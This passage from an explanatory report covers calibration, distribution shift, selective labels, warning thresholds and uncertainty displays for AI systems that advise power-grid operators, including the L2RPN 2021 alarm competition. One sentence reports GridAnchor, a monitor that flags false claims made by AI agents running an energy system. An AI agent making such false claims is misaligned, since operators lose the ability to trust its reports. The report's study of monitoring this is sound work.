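An operator who considered only expected cost would not pay the extra 325 euros. The paper reports that the expected loss falls from 14.70 to 9.30 euros, a saving of 5.40. But the probabilities and losses in its tables imply that it rises to about 17 euros, because the new plan relies more on the generator that fails most often. Reducing the worst loss can therefore increase the average loss, and the researchers' condition makes this trade-off an explicit choice.

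Whether the N-1 plan is acceptable now depends on ε. It is acceptable again if ε is 1 in 100, but not if ε is 1 in 100,000. A probability of 1 in 100,000 per hour corresponds to about one event in 11 years, so a control room could not check it against its own records in any reasonable time. The condition also offers no protection against a disaster that is missing from the scenarios. This is a good reason to simulate some severe events however unlikely they seem, and to show the operator probability and severity separately.

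In the running example, a rule that allows a million-euro loss in at most 2% of cases would exclude A and C and leave B. A 4% rule would also allow A, which would then be preferred because its expected cost is lower than B's. If A really fails 10% of the time, neither rule should allow it, but the 4% rule still would because the system compares the limit with the stated failure probability of 3%.

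## When do the stated probabilities become wrong?

A failure probability of 3% can be right when developers test the system and far too low a year later, even if nobody has changed the software, because conditions on the network may have changed. The system may also have learned from too few failures or from an inaccurate simulator, or its measurements may be wrong. The records that engineers use to check the system may leave out every recommendation the operators rejected.

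### New equipment, new demand and extreme weather

Distribution shift is a change in conditions that makes new cases differ from those used to train or calibrate the model. Sometimes the only change is that familiar situations become more or less common. In the earlier storm example, actions with 90% stated confidence succeeded 92% of the time in calm weather and 52% in storms, which made up 5% of the cases. If a stormy winter raises that share to 20%, the overall success rate of these actions falls from 90% to 84%, even though the model works as well as before in each kind of weather.

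New demand can have the same effect, for example when electric car charging makes heavily loaded evenings more common. Extreme weather, such as a heatwave hotter than any in the training data, can also force the model to extrapolate to temperatures at which its training never penalised wrong answers.

New equipment can change how the inputs relate to the outcome. *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening* (2026) examines this problem in neural networks trained to calculate power flows on one grid layout. When the layout changes, the same demand and generation produce different flows, so the network can be wrong even when its inputs look ordinary. Some networks receive the new layout as an input, but the paper argues that this alone does not solve the problem.

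### How much calibration gets worse

The standard large comparison is old and does not involve infrastructure. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained image classifiers on normal photographs, then tested them on photographs distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of severity. They also predicted clicks on online advertisements from numerical and categorical data, and randomly replaced some of the categories to simulate shift.

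The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE), in percentage points, for the advertisements and for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the shifted tests exceeded.

| Method | Photographs, median | Photographs, upper quartile | Ad clicks, median | Ad clicks, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 9.7 | 13.5 |
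| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 11.3 | 14.9 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 14.1 |

Temperature scaling worked well on the original photographs and on mild distortions, but its error grew quickly as the distortions became stronger. On the advertisements, it was worse than no correction. Ensembles were the best method on most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit. But they did not improve the ECE on the advertisements, which resemble control-room data more than photographs do.

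The same researchers also trained models to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA and then mixed in bacteria from 60 other classes. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time.

Newer methods reduce the loss of calibration but do not remove it. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) took models trained on photographs and tested them on sketches of the same objects. The uncorrected models had an ECE above 55%, and the paper's method often reduced it to below 15%. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) also reports a lower ECE for its method than for most competing methods at every level of distortion. An error of 10 or 15 points would still be enough to reverse the choice between options A and B in the running example. The sketches also change only how the objects look, whereas a new power line changes the correct answer.

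There is less evidence from infrastructure. The closest result so far is from Somers's wind farm study, where coverage fell to about 55% when strong winds followed a forecast of moderate ones.

### Too few failures to learn from

Control rooms work to prevent failures, so their records contain few. Suppose an action like option A, the free switching action, fails 10% of the time, and the records contain 20 similar cases. There is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that none of the 20 failed. A model that learned from 20 cases without a failure could state a failure probability close to zero, although the true probability is twice the 5% break-even point with option B.

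Developers often add extra failures to the training data, which helps the model recognise them but distorts its probabilities. If failures make up 1% of real cases but 50% of training cases, the model may state a 50% chance of failure when the real chance is 1%. Developers can correct this by dividing the stated odds by 99 or by recalibrating the model on data with the real 1% failure rate. Neither correction adds information about kinds of failure missing from the data, such as a railway junction freezing for the first time.

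### Simulators that differ from the real network

Simulated failures are plentiful, but a system trained on them learns how often actions succeed in the simulator, which can differ from how often they succeed in practice. Suppose the simulator assumes that every breaker opens on command, and option A succeeds in 97% of simulations. If the real breaker opens only 95% of the time, option A succeeds about 92% of the time (0.97 × 0.95). Its failure probability is then 8% instead of 3%, so option B would cost less on average.

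If a simulator contains a false assumption, further tests in it won't reveal the error, so engineers need to compare the simulator with real events, for example by replaying past switching operations in it. This works for common operations, but a grid company may have no real example of the double fault its engineers worry about most.

### Missing and manipulated measurements

A well-calibrated model can also give the wrong probability when its inputs are wrong. Suppose a meter stops working when a line is at 80% of its limit, and the software keeps using the last value. The real loading then rises to 97%. If the system recommends an action that adds 10 percentage points to the line's loading, it calculates a safe 90% and may display high confidence, but the line reaches 107%.

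The power entering and leaving a substation has to balance, so a single false measurement often stands out. But an attacker who can change several measurements can make them agree with one another, and the model then receives false inputs that look normal.

According to CORDIS, AI4REALNET includes such disturbances in its tests through "perturbation agents", programs that simulate cyberattacks and failures in each sector. They are part of an evaluation plan with 62 KPIs and 12 scenarios. The tests measure robustness (how well performance holds up under a disturbance) and resilience (how the system recovers afterwards).

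Robustness and resilience can differ for agents that manage congestion. Suppose false measurements lead one agent to let a line reach 104% of its limit and stay there for an hour, while another lets it reach 110% but brings it back below the limit in ten minutes. The first agent is more robust because its peak overload is smaller, and the second is more resilient because it recovers sooner. The progress report gives no scores for the project's congestion agents. Even good scores would not show whether the confidence displayed to the operator falls when the agent is under attack, so testers should record the stated confidence during each disturbance and compare it with the success rate.

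*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) shows how much a disturbance can reduce an agent's performance. Its agents run a simulated 14-bus grid without an operator. In normal conditions, a standard reinforcement learning agent kept the grid running for an average of 164 out of 200 steps. After a forced line outage, it lasted fewer than 50. Any confidence estimate based on the normal runs would have been much too high after the outage.

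Malik's own design consistently lasted the full 200 steps. It adds a layer of planning and a "shield", which simulates each proposed action one step ahead and rejects any that would overload a line. But the test grid is a simulation, so the experiment does not show how well the shield works when its model of the grid is wrong.

### Outcomes hidden by the operator

When an operator rejects a recommendation, nobody learns whether it would have worked. The following invented example shows how this affects the measured success rate.

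| Operator's decision | Recommendations | Successes, actual or hypothetical | Success rate | In the records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 700 | 665 | 95% | Yes |
| Rejected | 300 | 180 | 60% | No |
| All | 1,000 | 845 | 84.5% | No |

Suppose the system stated 90% confidence for all 1,000 recommendations. The recorded success rate is 95%, so the system looks too cautious, and engineers who recalibrate it will raise its confidence to 95%. But the true success rate across all 1,000 recommendations was below 90%, so the system was already overconfident and the correction makes it more so.

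The bias is large here because the operators are good at spotting bad recommendations. If they rejected recommendations at random, the records would give the right rate on average. If they mostly rejected sound but unfamiliar actions, the records would make the system look worse than it is.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, called verification bias, which arises when only some patients receive the definitive test that shows whether a diagnosis was right.

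Without assumptions about the 300 rejected recommendations, the records show only that the overall success rate is between 66.5%, if all 300 would have failed, and 96.5%, if all would have succeeded. Collecting more records does not narrow this range, because its width equals the share of recommendations that were rejected. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same gap in lending, where a lender never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

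Retraining on the accepted cases can make the problem permanent. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which a range of models all lead to accepting only one kind of case, which always has the same outcome. The new data then cannot be used to correct the model's predictions for the other cases.

Engineers can try to correct the recorded success rate by simulating the rejected recommendations. If 240 of the 300 succeed in simulation, the estimated overall rate is 90.5%, which is closer to the true 84.5% than the recorded 95%. It is still too high, perhaps because the operators knew something that the simulation left out, such as a field crew's warning. Engineers can also simulate the accepted recommendations and compare the results with what happened, but good agreement there does not guarantee accuracy for the rejected ones.

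Differences between operators can also help. If one operator accepts 90% of recommendations and another accepts 60%, the first operator's records contain outcomes for many cases that the second would have rejected. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses such differences to compare a model with human decision-makers, even when the humans relied on facts missing from the data. This requires the operators to face similar cases, which is doubtful if the most experienced ones work the hardest shifts. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), an exact answer also requires overly strong assumptions.

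The usual correction for a biased sample is less promising. It gives extra weight to accepted cases that resemble rejected ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such corrections often fail even if the data include everything the decision-makers knew. For example, if every operator rejects a certain kind of switching action, there are no accepted cases of that kind to weight.

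### Remedies that can act before an error

A system can compare each new case with its training data and raise an alarm if the case is too different. *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates* (2026), a paper on nuclear fusion, sets the alarm threshold using only familiar cases, normally so that 1% of them exceed it. This fixes the false-alarm rate in advance. At that threshold, a control-room system that checked its inputs every five minutes would raise about three false alarms a day.

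Checks on single cases can miss a gradual change. One evening of heavy load may be normal, but a month of them suggests that demand has changed. *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for the software package DataEval, therefore distinguishes detecting unfamiliar single cases from "drift detection", which compares a batch of new data with the training data.

Neither check uses outcomes, so both can warn the operator before a recommendation fails. For the same reason, they miss changes that do not show in the inputs, such as a breaker that has become unreliable or a false measurement within the normal range. An unfamiliar case is also not necessarily dangerous, and the model may handle it well.

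After an alarm, the system can widen its stated ranges. AI4REALNET is studying evidential networks for this kind of uncertainty. Such a network outputs a distribution over possible probabilities instead of a single probability, and the distribution should be wide when the network has little evidence.

Developers can also adjust the ranges from split conformal prediction by weighting the calibration cases. If storms made up 5% of those cases and now make up 20%, each storm case gets a weight of 4 and each calm case a weight of 0.84. This assumes storms still affect the grid as they did before. When the calibration data contain no comparable cases, the method returns an infinite range. The fusion paper calls this the correct answer, but it does not help an operator choose between two actions.

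### Remedies that respond only after errors

Adaptive conformal prediction (its developers call it adaptive conformal inference) widens the ranges after misses and narrows them after successes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use the update rule

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the long-run miss rate the developers want, such as 10%, and αₜ is the miss rate the method uses to set the range at step t. The error term errₜ is 1 if the true value fell outside that range and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α at 10% and γ at 0.005, the value in the paper's experiments, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.45 percentage points and each success raises it by 0.05 points, so αₜ stays level on average when one range in ten misses.

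If αₜ starts at 10%, the rule guarantees that the average miss rate over T steps differs from 10% by at most (0.9 + γ)/(γT), or 181/T with this step size. This holds however conditions change. The limit is 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and falls to 1 point after about 18,100 steps, or two years of hourly forecasts. Coverage usually gets close to the target much sooner, but this is not guaranteed.

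Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. They show four stocks where ranges with a fixed α clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive ranges contained the actual volatility close to 90% of the time, measured over periods of about two years.

A storm is much shorter than that. Suppose it lasts two hours and the system makes a forecast every 15 minutes. Even if all eight ranges miss, αₜ falls only from 10% to 6.4%, so the ranges widen only slightly. A step size of 0.05 reacts faster, but three misses in a row then produce an infinite range.

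Later methods try to improve this trade-off. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adapts to changes in the size of the shift, and *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) aims to restore coverage soon after a shift. *When World Models Lie* (2026) applies the original rule to learned simulators whose predictions turn out to be wrong. Each method must observe errors before it can correct for them.

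Rejected recommendations are a further difficulty because they are never carried out, and these methods typically need to see the true outcome every time, as *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) points out. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (2026) needs only the success or failure of the chosen option, but this is also unknown for a rejected option. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) instead requests the outcome in a small share of cases. That share is inversely proportional to the cube root of the total number of cases, so 1,000 cases would require about 100 requests, ignoring constant factors. A control room could answer some of these requests with a detailed simulation, but the answers would then contain the simulator's errors.

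Recalibrating on a schedule, such as monthly, also relies on past outcomes. If a new power line enters service the day after a recalibration, the stated probabilities may be wrong for a month. Recalibrating whenever the equipment changes shortens the delay, but engineers still have to collect outcomes under the new conditions. Split conformal prediction needs at least nine outcomes for a 90% range. With exactly nine, it uses the largest error as the bound, so one unusual case can make every range very wide.

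For planned changes, engineers can avoid the wait by simulating the new layout and recalibrating before the line enters service. The stated probabilities then depend on the simulator until there are enough real outcomes to replace the simulated ones.

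## When should the system warn the operator or decline to recommend?

A correct probability doesn't help an operator who doesn't see it. If the confidence in an action falls from 95% to 70% while a dispatcher is on the phone, the dispatcher may miss the change. Instead of only updating the number, the system can interrupt with a warning. It can also abstain, meaning it declines to recommend anything and leaves the case to the operator.

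*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot et al., 2021) distinguishes a passive approach, which attaches a confidence level to every suggestion, from an active one, which alerts the operator when confidence is low. Automated cars usually take the active approach by warning the driver to take over. Active warnings spare the operator from constantly watching confidence levels, which Marot and colleagues suspect may be physiologically impossible. But someone must decide in advance which probabilities justify an interruption.

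### The warning threshold

Let p be the probability that an action fails, D the loss if it fails without a warning, L the part of that loss that a warning would avert, and c the cost of interrupting the operator. Without a warning, the expected loss is pD. With a warning, it is c + p(D − L). The warning is worthwhile when the second figure is lower, which simplifies to

pL > c, or p > c/L

In the running example, option A (switching a substation) has a 3% chance of failure, and a failure costs 1,000,000 euros. Suppose a warning would lead the operator to prepare a second action that averts half of this loss, so L is 500,000 euros. If an interruption costs the equivalent of 5,000 euros, the threshold is 1%, and the system should warn the operator even though its confidence in the action is 97%. But a 40% chance that a few passengers miss a connection may not justify a warning if the dispatcher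 could save them only a few minutes. A fixed rule such as "warn when confidence is below 80%" would be wrong in both cases.

The threshold also rises as the last time to decide approaches, because the operator can do less in response and L falls. If a warning about option A would avert a loss of only 50,000 euros, the threshold rises to 10% and the interruption is no longer worthwhile. This favours early warnings, but early probabilities are less certain. In the earlier example of two aircraft on crossing paths, the probability of a conflict fell from 27% to 3% between 20 and 5 minutes before their closest approach, so an early warning would probably have been unnecessary.

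The cost of interrupting the operator is hard to measure. It includes the work they put aside and the risk that they stop responding after too many false warnings. If the cost is between 2,000 and 20,000 euros, the warning threshold for option A is between 0.4% and 4%, so the option's 3% chance of failure could be above or below the threshold. Developers should check how much the number of warnings changes over the plausible range of costs. They also need good calibration at low probabilities, where there are few failures to test it on.

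### Why most warnings can be false

Failures are rare in a well-run control room, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false warnings. Suppose 1% of hours end in failure, and a detector catches 90% of the failures but also gives a warning in 5% of the other hours. Over 10,000 hours, the results would be:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No failure | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
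| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 warnings, or about 15%, come before a failure. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(failure | warning) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.15

The 5% false-alarm rate is a share of the quiet hours, but 85% of the warnings the operator sees are false. Catching every failure would raise the share of correct warnings only from 15% to 17%. For half of the warnings to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

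A detector may be useful even if most of its warnings are false. If a warning before a failure averts a loss of 500,000 euros, the average benefit per warning is about 77,000 euros, far more than the assumed cost of 5,000. But the message should give the 15% probability of failure, because "failure imminent" would be wrong most of the time. The number of warnings also matters, because this detector would give about 1.4 a day and a control room with 20 similar detectors would receive about 28.

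False alarms may also be more common when the operator already has a real problem to deal with. *GridAnchor* (2026) describes a detector that flags false claims by AI agents running an energy system. With a target false-alarm rate of 5%, it wrongly flagged 5.07% of true claims when no agent was making false ones, but 16.74% of true claims made at the same time as a false one.

### The 2021 competition

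RTE, the French grid company, runs the "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions, in which software agents operate a simulated grid. The 2021 edition, "Learning to run a power network with trust", had 100 participants and required agents to decide when to alert an operator. The agents carried out their own actions. No human operators took part, and the organisers represented the operator's attention as a number.

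Each agent had to run part of the 118-bus test grid in five-minute steps through 24 one-week scenarios. About once a day, a simulated opponent disconnected one of ten lines for two to eight hours, and it chose heavily loaded lines more often. The agent failed a scenario as soon as any customers lost power.

Each alarm cost one unit of an "attention budget", which could hold at most three units and recovered by 1.5 units a day. With 288 steps in a day, the budget b changed as follows:

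- after an alarm: bₜ₊₁ = bₜ − 1
- otherwise: bₜ₊₁ = bₜ + 1.5/288, up to a maximum of 3

An agent with a full budget could therefore send three alarms in a row, but then had to wait 16 hours for another. The cost c in the warning rule is concrete here because an alarm sent now may not be available later. An agent with one alarm left should roughly compare the chance of failure in the next hour with the chance over the 16 hours it would wait for another alarm.

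The organisers considered 35 minutes before a failure the ideal time for an alarm, as the operator would have time to study the problem. An alarm in the last 10 minutes was too late to count, and one more than an hour ahead was too early. Each alarm also had to say which of three areas of the grid was in danger. The alarm score for each scenario was:

- 100 points if the grid survived the week
- up to 100 points if it failed after a valid alarm, depending on the timing, with a third of the points lost for naming the wrong area
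- −200 points if it failed without a valid alarm

Alarm scores made up 30% of the total, and the cost of operating the grid made up the other 70%.

The timing formula printed in the paper does not match its results. For an alarm sent m minutes before the failure, the printed formula is linear, 1 − |m − 35|/25. The reported scores instead fit a squared term, 1 − ((m − 35)/25)², which also appears in RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward*. The table compares them for alarms that lost a third of their points for the area:

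| Minutes before failure | Linear formula | Squared formula | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 13 | 24 | 24 |
| 20 | 27 | 43 | 42.7 |
| 35 | 67 | 67 | 66.7 |
| 40 | 53 | 64 | 64 |
| 45 | 40 | 56 | 56 |

The squared version is more lenient toward alarms that are slightly early or late. (The published code has a different default penalty for the wrong area, halving the score instead of removing a third.)

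The two best agents, Xd_silly and SupremaciaChina, each completed 16 of the 24 scenarios. Xd_silly gave valid alarms in 5 of its 8 failures, and SupremaciaChina in 4 of 8. The scores imply that only one of these nine alarms identified the correct area. The agents also sent alarms before the other seven failures, but six came just 10 minutes before the failure and one came 75 minutes before. Marot and colleagues explain that late alarms often followed an attack on a high-voltage line, after which the agent failed too soon for the alarm to be valid.

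The 10-minute cut-off strongly affected the scores. In one scenario, the agents failed within five minutes of each other. Xd_silly sent its alarm 10 minutes before it failed and scored −200, while SupremaciaChina sent one 15 minutes before and scored 24. Five extra minutes would help a real operator, but probably by less than the gap in scores implies.

Some of the good timing was also luck. In two scenarios, both agents sent their last alarms between 35 and 45 minutes before failure, close to the ideal. But both had used up their alarm budgets, and Marot and colleagues think they would probably have sent more alarms if they could have.

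Xd_silly was better than SupremaciaChina at saving its alarms. It had too little budget for another alarm 1.5% of the time, compared with 10% for SupremaciaChina. Xd_silly used a neural network to estimate the effects of possible actions, searched for sequences of up to four actions, and simulated the most promising ones. It raised an alarm only if none of the simulated sequences relieved the overload. SupremaciaChina combined rules about overloads and disconnected lines with a model that estimated whether an alarm was appropriate, using a threshold of 70%.

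Even Xd_silly sent roughly 80 alarms (0.63 a day over the 132 simulated days that it kept the grid running) but failed only eight times. Most of these alarms therefore did not come shortly before a failure, though some may have marked real dangers that the agent then resolved. The competition penalised false alarms only through the budget. Grid2Op has a separate "alert" feature with a direct penalty. By RTE's description, an agent loses one point by default if it sends an alert before an attack that it then survives.

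Marot and colleagues also tested simple alarm rules in 24 month-long scenarios. One rule sent an alarm whenever a line was out of service and there was an overload. It gave valid alarms in 14 scenarios for an agent that never acted, but in only 10 for a more capable agent that simulated and carried out remedial actions. Adding a simulation of possible attacks raised these figures to 21 and 13. The capable agent solved some of the overloads itself, so the rule wasted its limited alarms on problems that didn't need the operator. A useful warning system therefore has to predict both whether there will be a problem and whether the agent can solve it.

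### Predicting when an agent will fail

In *Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) trained models to make this prediction. They used three agents on a simulated 118-bus grid. One did nothing, and the other two switched substations when lines became heavily loaded. Each agent ran 1,662 one-week scenarios ten times, with random variation. Together, the three agents produced about 40,000 failures.

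For each failure, the researchers recorded the state of the grid 5, 15 and 25 minutes beforehand. They added about the same number of heavily loaded states that were not followed by a failure within 25 minutes. Five models then classified each state as survival or as failure in 5, 15 or 25 minutes. The best model, LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, chose the right class 82% of the time. It was 87% accurate at the simpler task of telling survival from failure, both on the main test data and on 6,036 states from a separate set of scenarios.

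These figures are much better than chance, since always predicting survival would be right about half the time. But half the test states came shortly before a failure, far more than in real operation. If the model catches 87% of failures and gives false alarms in 13% of other cases, and failures follow only 1% of states, about 6% of its warnings would be correct. The share in real operation could be higher, because the surviving test states were all heavily loaded and the model might give fewer false alarms when loads are lighter.

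The model was also less confident further ahead of a failure, when the operator had more time to act. Five minutes before a failure, it gave the correct class an average probability of 81%, but twenty-five minutes before, it gave survival an average probability of 38%. Lehna and colleagues point out that a sudden event, such as an attack on a line, can quickly destabilise a grid that had looked safe.

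Of the 30 inputs that contributed most to the predictions, 16 measured how long a particular line had been overloaded. The model therefore relies partly on problems that operators can already see. About a tenth of all the failures happened after the opponent disconnected one particular line, which caused a cascade within 15 minutes that the agents could not prevent. Lehna and colleagues consider this a design error in the test grid, so those failures are weak evidence of how predictable real ones are.

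The European project AI4REALNET partly funded this study and has continued the work. *Building smarter grids with AI* (Bessa, 2025) cites the study when presenting the project's method for predicting agent failures. According to the project's progress report on CORDIS, graph neural networks have since improved the predictions, but the report gives no accuracy figures. LF Energy's slides list failure prediction among the "alarm functions" of AINETUS, the project's open-source package, but LF Energy's project page lists "smart alarm management" as a planned use.

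Lehna and colleagues predict whether the grid will fail while a given agent is in charge, but an operator choosing between recommendations needs to know how the risk differs between them. *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems* (2026) replays the same grid state in Grid2Op with different actions and trains a model to predict how the grid develops after each one, including the risk of collapse. The model then ranks the actions. In the training simulations, nobody intervenes again after the first action, so the predicted risk may be too high for a control room where the operator can correct a mistake.

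### Handing over too late

An operator who takes over from an AI system needs time to understand the situation. Marot and colleagues describe the "out-of-the-loop" effect, in which operators stop actively following a system that seems reliable. When they suddenly have to intervene, they don't know what or where the problem is. Human-factors researchers call this a loss of situation awareness.

The warning therefore has to come before the last time to decide, early enough to leave time for study:

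latest useful warning = deadline − lead time of the action − time to study the problem

In the opening example, protection equipment will disconnect a line at 15:00. If the operator needs 20 minutes to study the problem, the warning must come by 14:35 for a switching operation that takes 5 minutes, or by 14:15 for a power station that needs 25 minutes to change its output. The competition's ideal of 35 minutes would be too short for the power station. Marot and colleagues note that future competitions may adjust this figure, and control rooms should measure how long their own operators need.

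The agent's earlier actions can make a handover harder. Lehna and colleagues grouped failures by their characteristics, and about 60% of those from the two active agents fell into one group. In this group, an average of 5.5 substations had a different layout than at the start of the scenario. An operator taking over would have to understand this new layout as well as the overload. Before SupremaciaChina failed in one competition scenario, it had also made a long series of changes that took the grid far from its usual layout.

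This problem should be smaller when the operator approves every action, because they have seen each change. But an operator can approve ten reasonable changes one at a time without clearly understanding their combined effect. The system could show how far the grid has moved from its normal layout and warn the operator before that layout becomes hard to restore.

### When to abstain

If the system abstains instead of showing a recommendation with a warning, the operator has to find an action themselves. Abstaining makes sense when the operator is likely to do better alone and the recommendation might mislead them or waste their time. Suppose the best available recommendation has a 30% chance of failure. If the operator has an hour to find an action and their choice would fail only 10% of the time, the system can reasonably abstain. If they have only ten minutes and their choice would fail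 half the time, the system should show the recommendation with a warning.

In the invented record of 300 recommendations used earlier, abstaining below 70% confidence would raise the success rate of the remaining recommendations from 73% to 80%. But the operator would have to solve a third of the cases without help, including 60 in which the recommendation would have worked. A success rate that excludes abstentions can therefore rise just because the system avoids difficult cases, so developers should also report how often it abstains and what happens when it does.

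A common objection to abstention is that it leaves people with only the hardest cases. The concern predates modern AI, and Marot and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article *Ironies of Automation* on the inherent problems of automating tasks. If an assistant handles calm weather well but abstains in storms, operators have to find actions by hand only in storms. They get little practice on easier cases and must work without help when time is shortest.

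The objection is weaker when a case is hard for the model but not for the operator. For example, if a line missing from the training data is out of service, an experienced operator may remember the last time it was under maintenance. Abstention helps much less when the uncertainty comes from chance, because the operator can't predict the outcome either. It is then better to show the probability and suggest a fallback.

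Control rooms can also reduce operators' loss of practice by having them regularly solve ordinary cases before seeing the recommendation and rehearse difficult ones in a simulator. When the system declines to recommend, it can still show the forecast, the actions it has ruled out and the time left to decide, so the operator doesn't start from nothing.

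## How should confidence, impact and risk be displayed?

An operator may have only a few minutes to read a recommendation. The format of a probability affects how easily they misread it, and the layout of the display affects whether they see alternatives and can tell what the system is unsure about.

### Six ways to show the same forecast

Suppose a system forecasts that a switching action will bring a line's loading down to about 90% of its limit, with a 10% chance that the line stays overloaded. A screen could show this in at least six ways:

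| Format | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Percentage | 90% chance of staying below the limit |
| Natural frequency | In 90 of 100 cases like this one, the line stays below the limit |
| Verbal term | Very likely to stay below the limit |
| Colour band | Green (for any chance of 90% or more) |
| Interval | Loading between 77% and 103%, with 90% probability |
| Quantile dot plot | Twenty dots, two of them above the limit |

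A quantile dot plot divides the forecast into equally likely outcomes and draws a dot for each. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) used plots with 20 dots, each worth a 5% chance. Turned on its side, the plot for this forecast would look like this:

| Loading | Dots |
|---|---|
| 70–75% | ● |
| 75–80% | ● |
| 80–85% | ●●●● |
| 85–90% | ●●●● |
| 90–95% | ●●●●● |
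| 95–100% | ●●● |
| 100–105% (overload) | ● |
| 105–110% (overload) | ● |

The operator can count two dots out of 20 and see a 10% chance of overload. The interval shows only that an overload is possible, so the operator has to guess how likely it is. According to *MetaExplorer* (2023), people widely misread intervals, and several experiments have found that dot plots lead to better statistical judgments. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020), a review, describes a study in which people estimated probabilities more accurately from dot plots than from density plots, which show the forecast as a smooth curve.

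Reading a probability correctly doesn't guarantee a good choice. The same review cites evidence that the best display for judging the size of an effect may not be the best for making a decision. *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (2023) therefore tests judgments and decisions separately. Its participants answer questions about probabilities and about costs or profits, using a dot plot, a density plot or a bar that shows the exact probability. Tests of a control-room display should include both kinds of question.

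The display format may matter less when the question is simple and the confidence estimates are very good. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023), online participants answered questions such as whether a student would pass a class. They performed similarly with different visualisations and types of uncertainty information. But the researchers used the correct answers to ensure that the uncertainty estimates were good, which a control room can't do.

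*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) compared percentages with natural frequencies. Fifty people with no training in diagnosing skin cancer judged 15 skin lesions, three of them cancerous, before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. Each person saw one of four confidence displays: none, the model's raw percentage, a calibrated percentage or a calibrated frequency. Across all four groups, accuracy rose from 53% before the suggestion to 67% after it, while the AI alone was right 80% of the time. These averages do not show which display worked best. With only about a dozen people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences between displays.

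The wording of its frequency message can also make a simple idea confusing. If a calibrated model is 72% confident that a lesion is benign, about 72 of 100 similar lesions should be benign. Participants instead read that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar lesions benign, and that 51 of those 72 would really be benign. A hurried reader might remember "51 out of 100". A control room should use a single count, such as "fails in 3 of 100 cases like this one".

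These experiments varied the format, the data or the type of question, but not the time available, so they don't show which format works best under time pressure. They also didn't test verbal terms or colour bands, but there are good reasons to avoid both for probabilities. "Very likely" may mean 80% to one operator and 95% to another. A green band that covers both 90% and 99% hides the fact that failure is ten times as likely at 90%. Colours make more sense for physical limits, where crossing the threshold matters in itself.

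Dot plots suit quantities such as loading or delay, but 20 dots are too few for rare failures. Each dot represents 5%, while in the running example option A fails 3% of the time and option B 1%. Writing "3 of 100" and "1 of 100" shows the difference in less space.

### What a single score hides

Some interfaces might combine everything into one score, such as "80 out of 100". This saves space but hides the reason for the doubt.

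The same failure probability can reflect doubt about the forecast or doubt about the models. Suppose a system tests an action with ten models in each of ten weather scenarios, and 10 of the 100 results show an overload, giving a failure probability of 10%. If all ten models predict an overload in the same windy scenario, the doubt comes from the forecast, and a newer wind forecast could resolve it. If one model predicts an overload in all ten scenarios and the other nine never do, the doubt comes from the models. A newer forecast would not help in that case, but a full simulation might.

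A score can also hide how severe a failure would be. An action with a 60% chance of losing 50,000 euros has the same expected loss as option A, which has a 3% chance of losing 1,000,000 euros. The operator should expect the first action to fail, whereas option A will probably work but needs a fallback.

Telling people why the system is uncertain may not be enough. In an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict and no explanation. Participants' average confidence in their decisions was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 respectively on a seven-point scale, with no significant difference. Their confidence did vary with the AI's certainty, averaging about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was low. A control-room screen would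 be more useful if it paired the reason for the doubt with something the operator can do about it, such as "few similar cases: run the full simulation".

### One recommendation or several options

If a screen shows only "Switch the substation: 97% chance of success", the operator can't see that rescheduling generation would fail less often. The display also encourages the operator to accept or reject the recommendation without comparing alternatives. An operator who distrusts it has to find another option from scratch, and a busy operator may just accept it.

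Miller proposes an alternative called evaluative AI in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023). The system may filter out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but the person decides which to examine. The system then gives evidence for and against each of those options, or compares it with another, and doesn't have to recommend any. The evidence for option A is that switching costs nothing and usually works, and the evidence against it is that a failure costs a million euros.

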